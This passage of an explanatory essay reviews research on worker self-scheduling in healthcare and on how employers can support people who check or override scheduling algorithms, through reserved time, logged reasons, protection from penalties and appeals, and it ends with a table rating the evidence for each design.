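Self-scheduling lets workers plan the rota together. Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2021), in *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work*, built an app for this and tried it for nine months in one unit of a German retirement home, where about 15 people worked. Under the old system, the unit's leader wrote the monthly schedule from requests in a paper notebook, and a central planner checked and sometimes changed it.

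Each worker could use the app to request up to three free shifts a month, later raised to five, and to see what colleagues had requested. An algorithm looked for combinations of requests that would leave the unit short of staff. The app then showed the workers involved the possible solutions, and they were supposed to settle the clash among themselves.

Eleven people made 105 requests. Five never used the app, and one woman made 26 requests, more than her ten least active colleagues combined. Nobody used the tool for settling clashes, because people mostly prevented them by looking at colleagues' requests and moving their own appointments, or by relying on a rule that whoever worked at Christmas had New Year off.

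Some workers held back from making requests even though nobody would have punished them for asking. One saw her partner only every second weekend, yet made only one request in nine months. She didn't expect colleagues to object, but said she was "too proud" to ask for time off to visit a Christmas market. Others rarely planned far enough ahead to make requests. The unit's leaders had to urge people to make them, so leaders were still needed after workers were given control.

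The central planner could still change the schedule, though he had agreed to do so only where the law required it. The old notebook also stayed in use, and some workers wrote requests in both places so that they could add a reason. The home's managers had suggested a unit whose workers got on well, and the trial had no comparison group. The trial helps explain why people do or don't use such control, but it can't show whether self-scheduling improved workers' health or the quality of the rota.

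An interview study suggests that a good rule for settling clashes over shifts would have to consider need as well as equal treatment. For *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) interviewed three nurses and then checked the main themes with a larger group of care workers. Participants generally wanted everyone to be treated equally, but when two people wanted the same shift off, they thought need should decide, so a doctor's appointment should come before a hairdresser's.

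Software can easily count free weekends, but it can't take need into account unless people enter their reasons for wanting the time off. Some of the nurses didn't want to share their reasons with everyone. It is therefore easier to ask workers about a street closure than about a hospital appointment. A worker may prefer to explain a private reason to one colleague in person, and the software then needs to accept what they agree on without requiring a reason.

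More influence over scheduling doesn't suit every worker. Uhde and colleagues' later article cites research linking self-scheduling to lower staff turnover, but also notes that some workers preferred a fixed schedule set by managers because it made their free time more predictable. It describes a prototype by Rönnberg and Larsson in which care workers submitted their ideal schedules and a group leader combined them on a computer. Some workers thought it was promising, while others feared losing influence over their hours.

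### Time, reasons, protection and appeal

An employer can also change the rules around the software instead of the software itself. The law already requires some employers to adopt several of these measures, but the evidence for them comes mostly from people's accounts of what went wrong without them.

Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the system can do, sees what it is doing and can control it. They recommend that employers name the people who can stop a system, demand a rerun or contest an output, and give them the time, training and authority to do so. They also want employers, before adopting a system, to secure access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent review. Their fieldwork shows why such measures might help, but they didn't compare workplaces with and without them.

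One of their cases shows why a reviewer may need to see the steps behind a result. An agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of flies by first averaging each fly's speed. It used only one fly, whose speed happened to be close enough to the group's for the answer to pass. The researchers noticed the error only when they reviewed the steps. Similarly, a forecast of 240 customers can be right because two errors cancelled out, and the same method may fail badly the following week.

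Reviewing every step takes time that employers seldom allow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. If an employer gives the reviewer five minutes, the reviewer can only check whether the answer looks plausible.

Head office at the women's clothing chain set aside no time for managers to make schedules and often sent them the payroll budget late. One manager said that getting the whole month's budget at once helped most in publishing schedules early. This is a reason to think reserved time would help, but the experiment didn't test that by giving it to only some shops.

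Logging the reason for each override would help an employer tell a swap for a hospital appointment from a disagreement with the forecast. But it also makes overriding more work than accepting, and the bonus example showed how much that matters. A short list of reasons with an optional comment would limit the extra work. The employer could also ask for reasons for a random sample of accepted rotas, so that people didn't have to explain their decisions only when they overruled the software.

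People who override a system need protection from embarrassment as well as dismissal. At Gap, if a manager used more hours than her budget allowed, her shop could be highlighted in red in an email to the whole district. A manager with a good reason to add two cashiers would have to weigh the extra sales against that embarrassment. Gap could have kept the budget but dropped the email, or added to the email the sales that the extra hours brought in. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects reviewers from punishment for overriding, but it is too new for us to know whether this changes what they do.

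A worker who appeals against a shift change needs an answer by the day before the shift, from someone who can change the rota and isn't the manager who made the disputed change. Larger employers could have one person handle appeals for many shops. This is a recommendation and has not been trialled.

A retailer could test fairly cheaply whether reserving time to check rotas helps managers catch forecasting errors. It could choose 50 of 100 shops at random, give their managers one paid hour a week for checking, and plant one error a month in the forecasts of all 100 shops. Over six months, each group would face 300 planted errors. If managers without the extra hour caught half of them, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 61% among managers with it. The extra time would cost $32,500 at $25 an hour. The retailer would need more shops if some managers caught nearly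 every error and others almost none.

### Designs, conditions and evidence

| Design | Condition it mainly serves | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting the forecast within limits | Authority, if the limits are wide enough | Good evidence from randomised experiments that people accept the model more; they had no private information |
| Entering the missing fact | Information | Indirect: experiments on adjusting forecasts and on showing people the algorithm's inputs |
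| Making one's own estimate first | Skill | Weak: many people abandoned a correct first judgement |
| A simple graph for quick checks | Information and time | Recommended after fieldwork, without a trial |
| Planted errors with a bonus | No penalty, by covering the cost of checking | Mathematical proof and simulations; no trial with workers |
| Gap's package of five practices | Authority, for managers and workers | One randomised experiment with a clear gain, which can't be credited to any single practice |
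| Publishing four weeks of schedules | Time, for workers to plan | One randomised experiment; workers noticed no difference |
| Self-scheduling app | Authority, for workers | One unit over nine months, without a comparison group |
| Paid time for checking | Time | Managers' accounts only; recommended without a trial |
| Logged reasons | Information, for the employer | Recommended without a trial |
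| Protection for people who override | No penalty | Required by law on some platforms; no results yet |
| Appeal before the shift starts | Authority, through a reviewer who can change the rota | Recommended without a trial |
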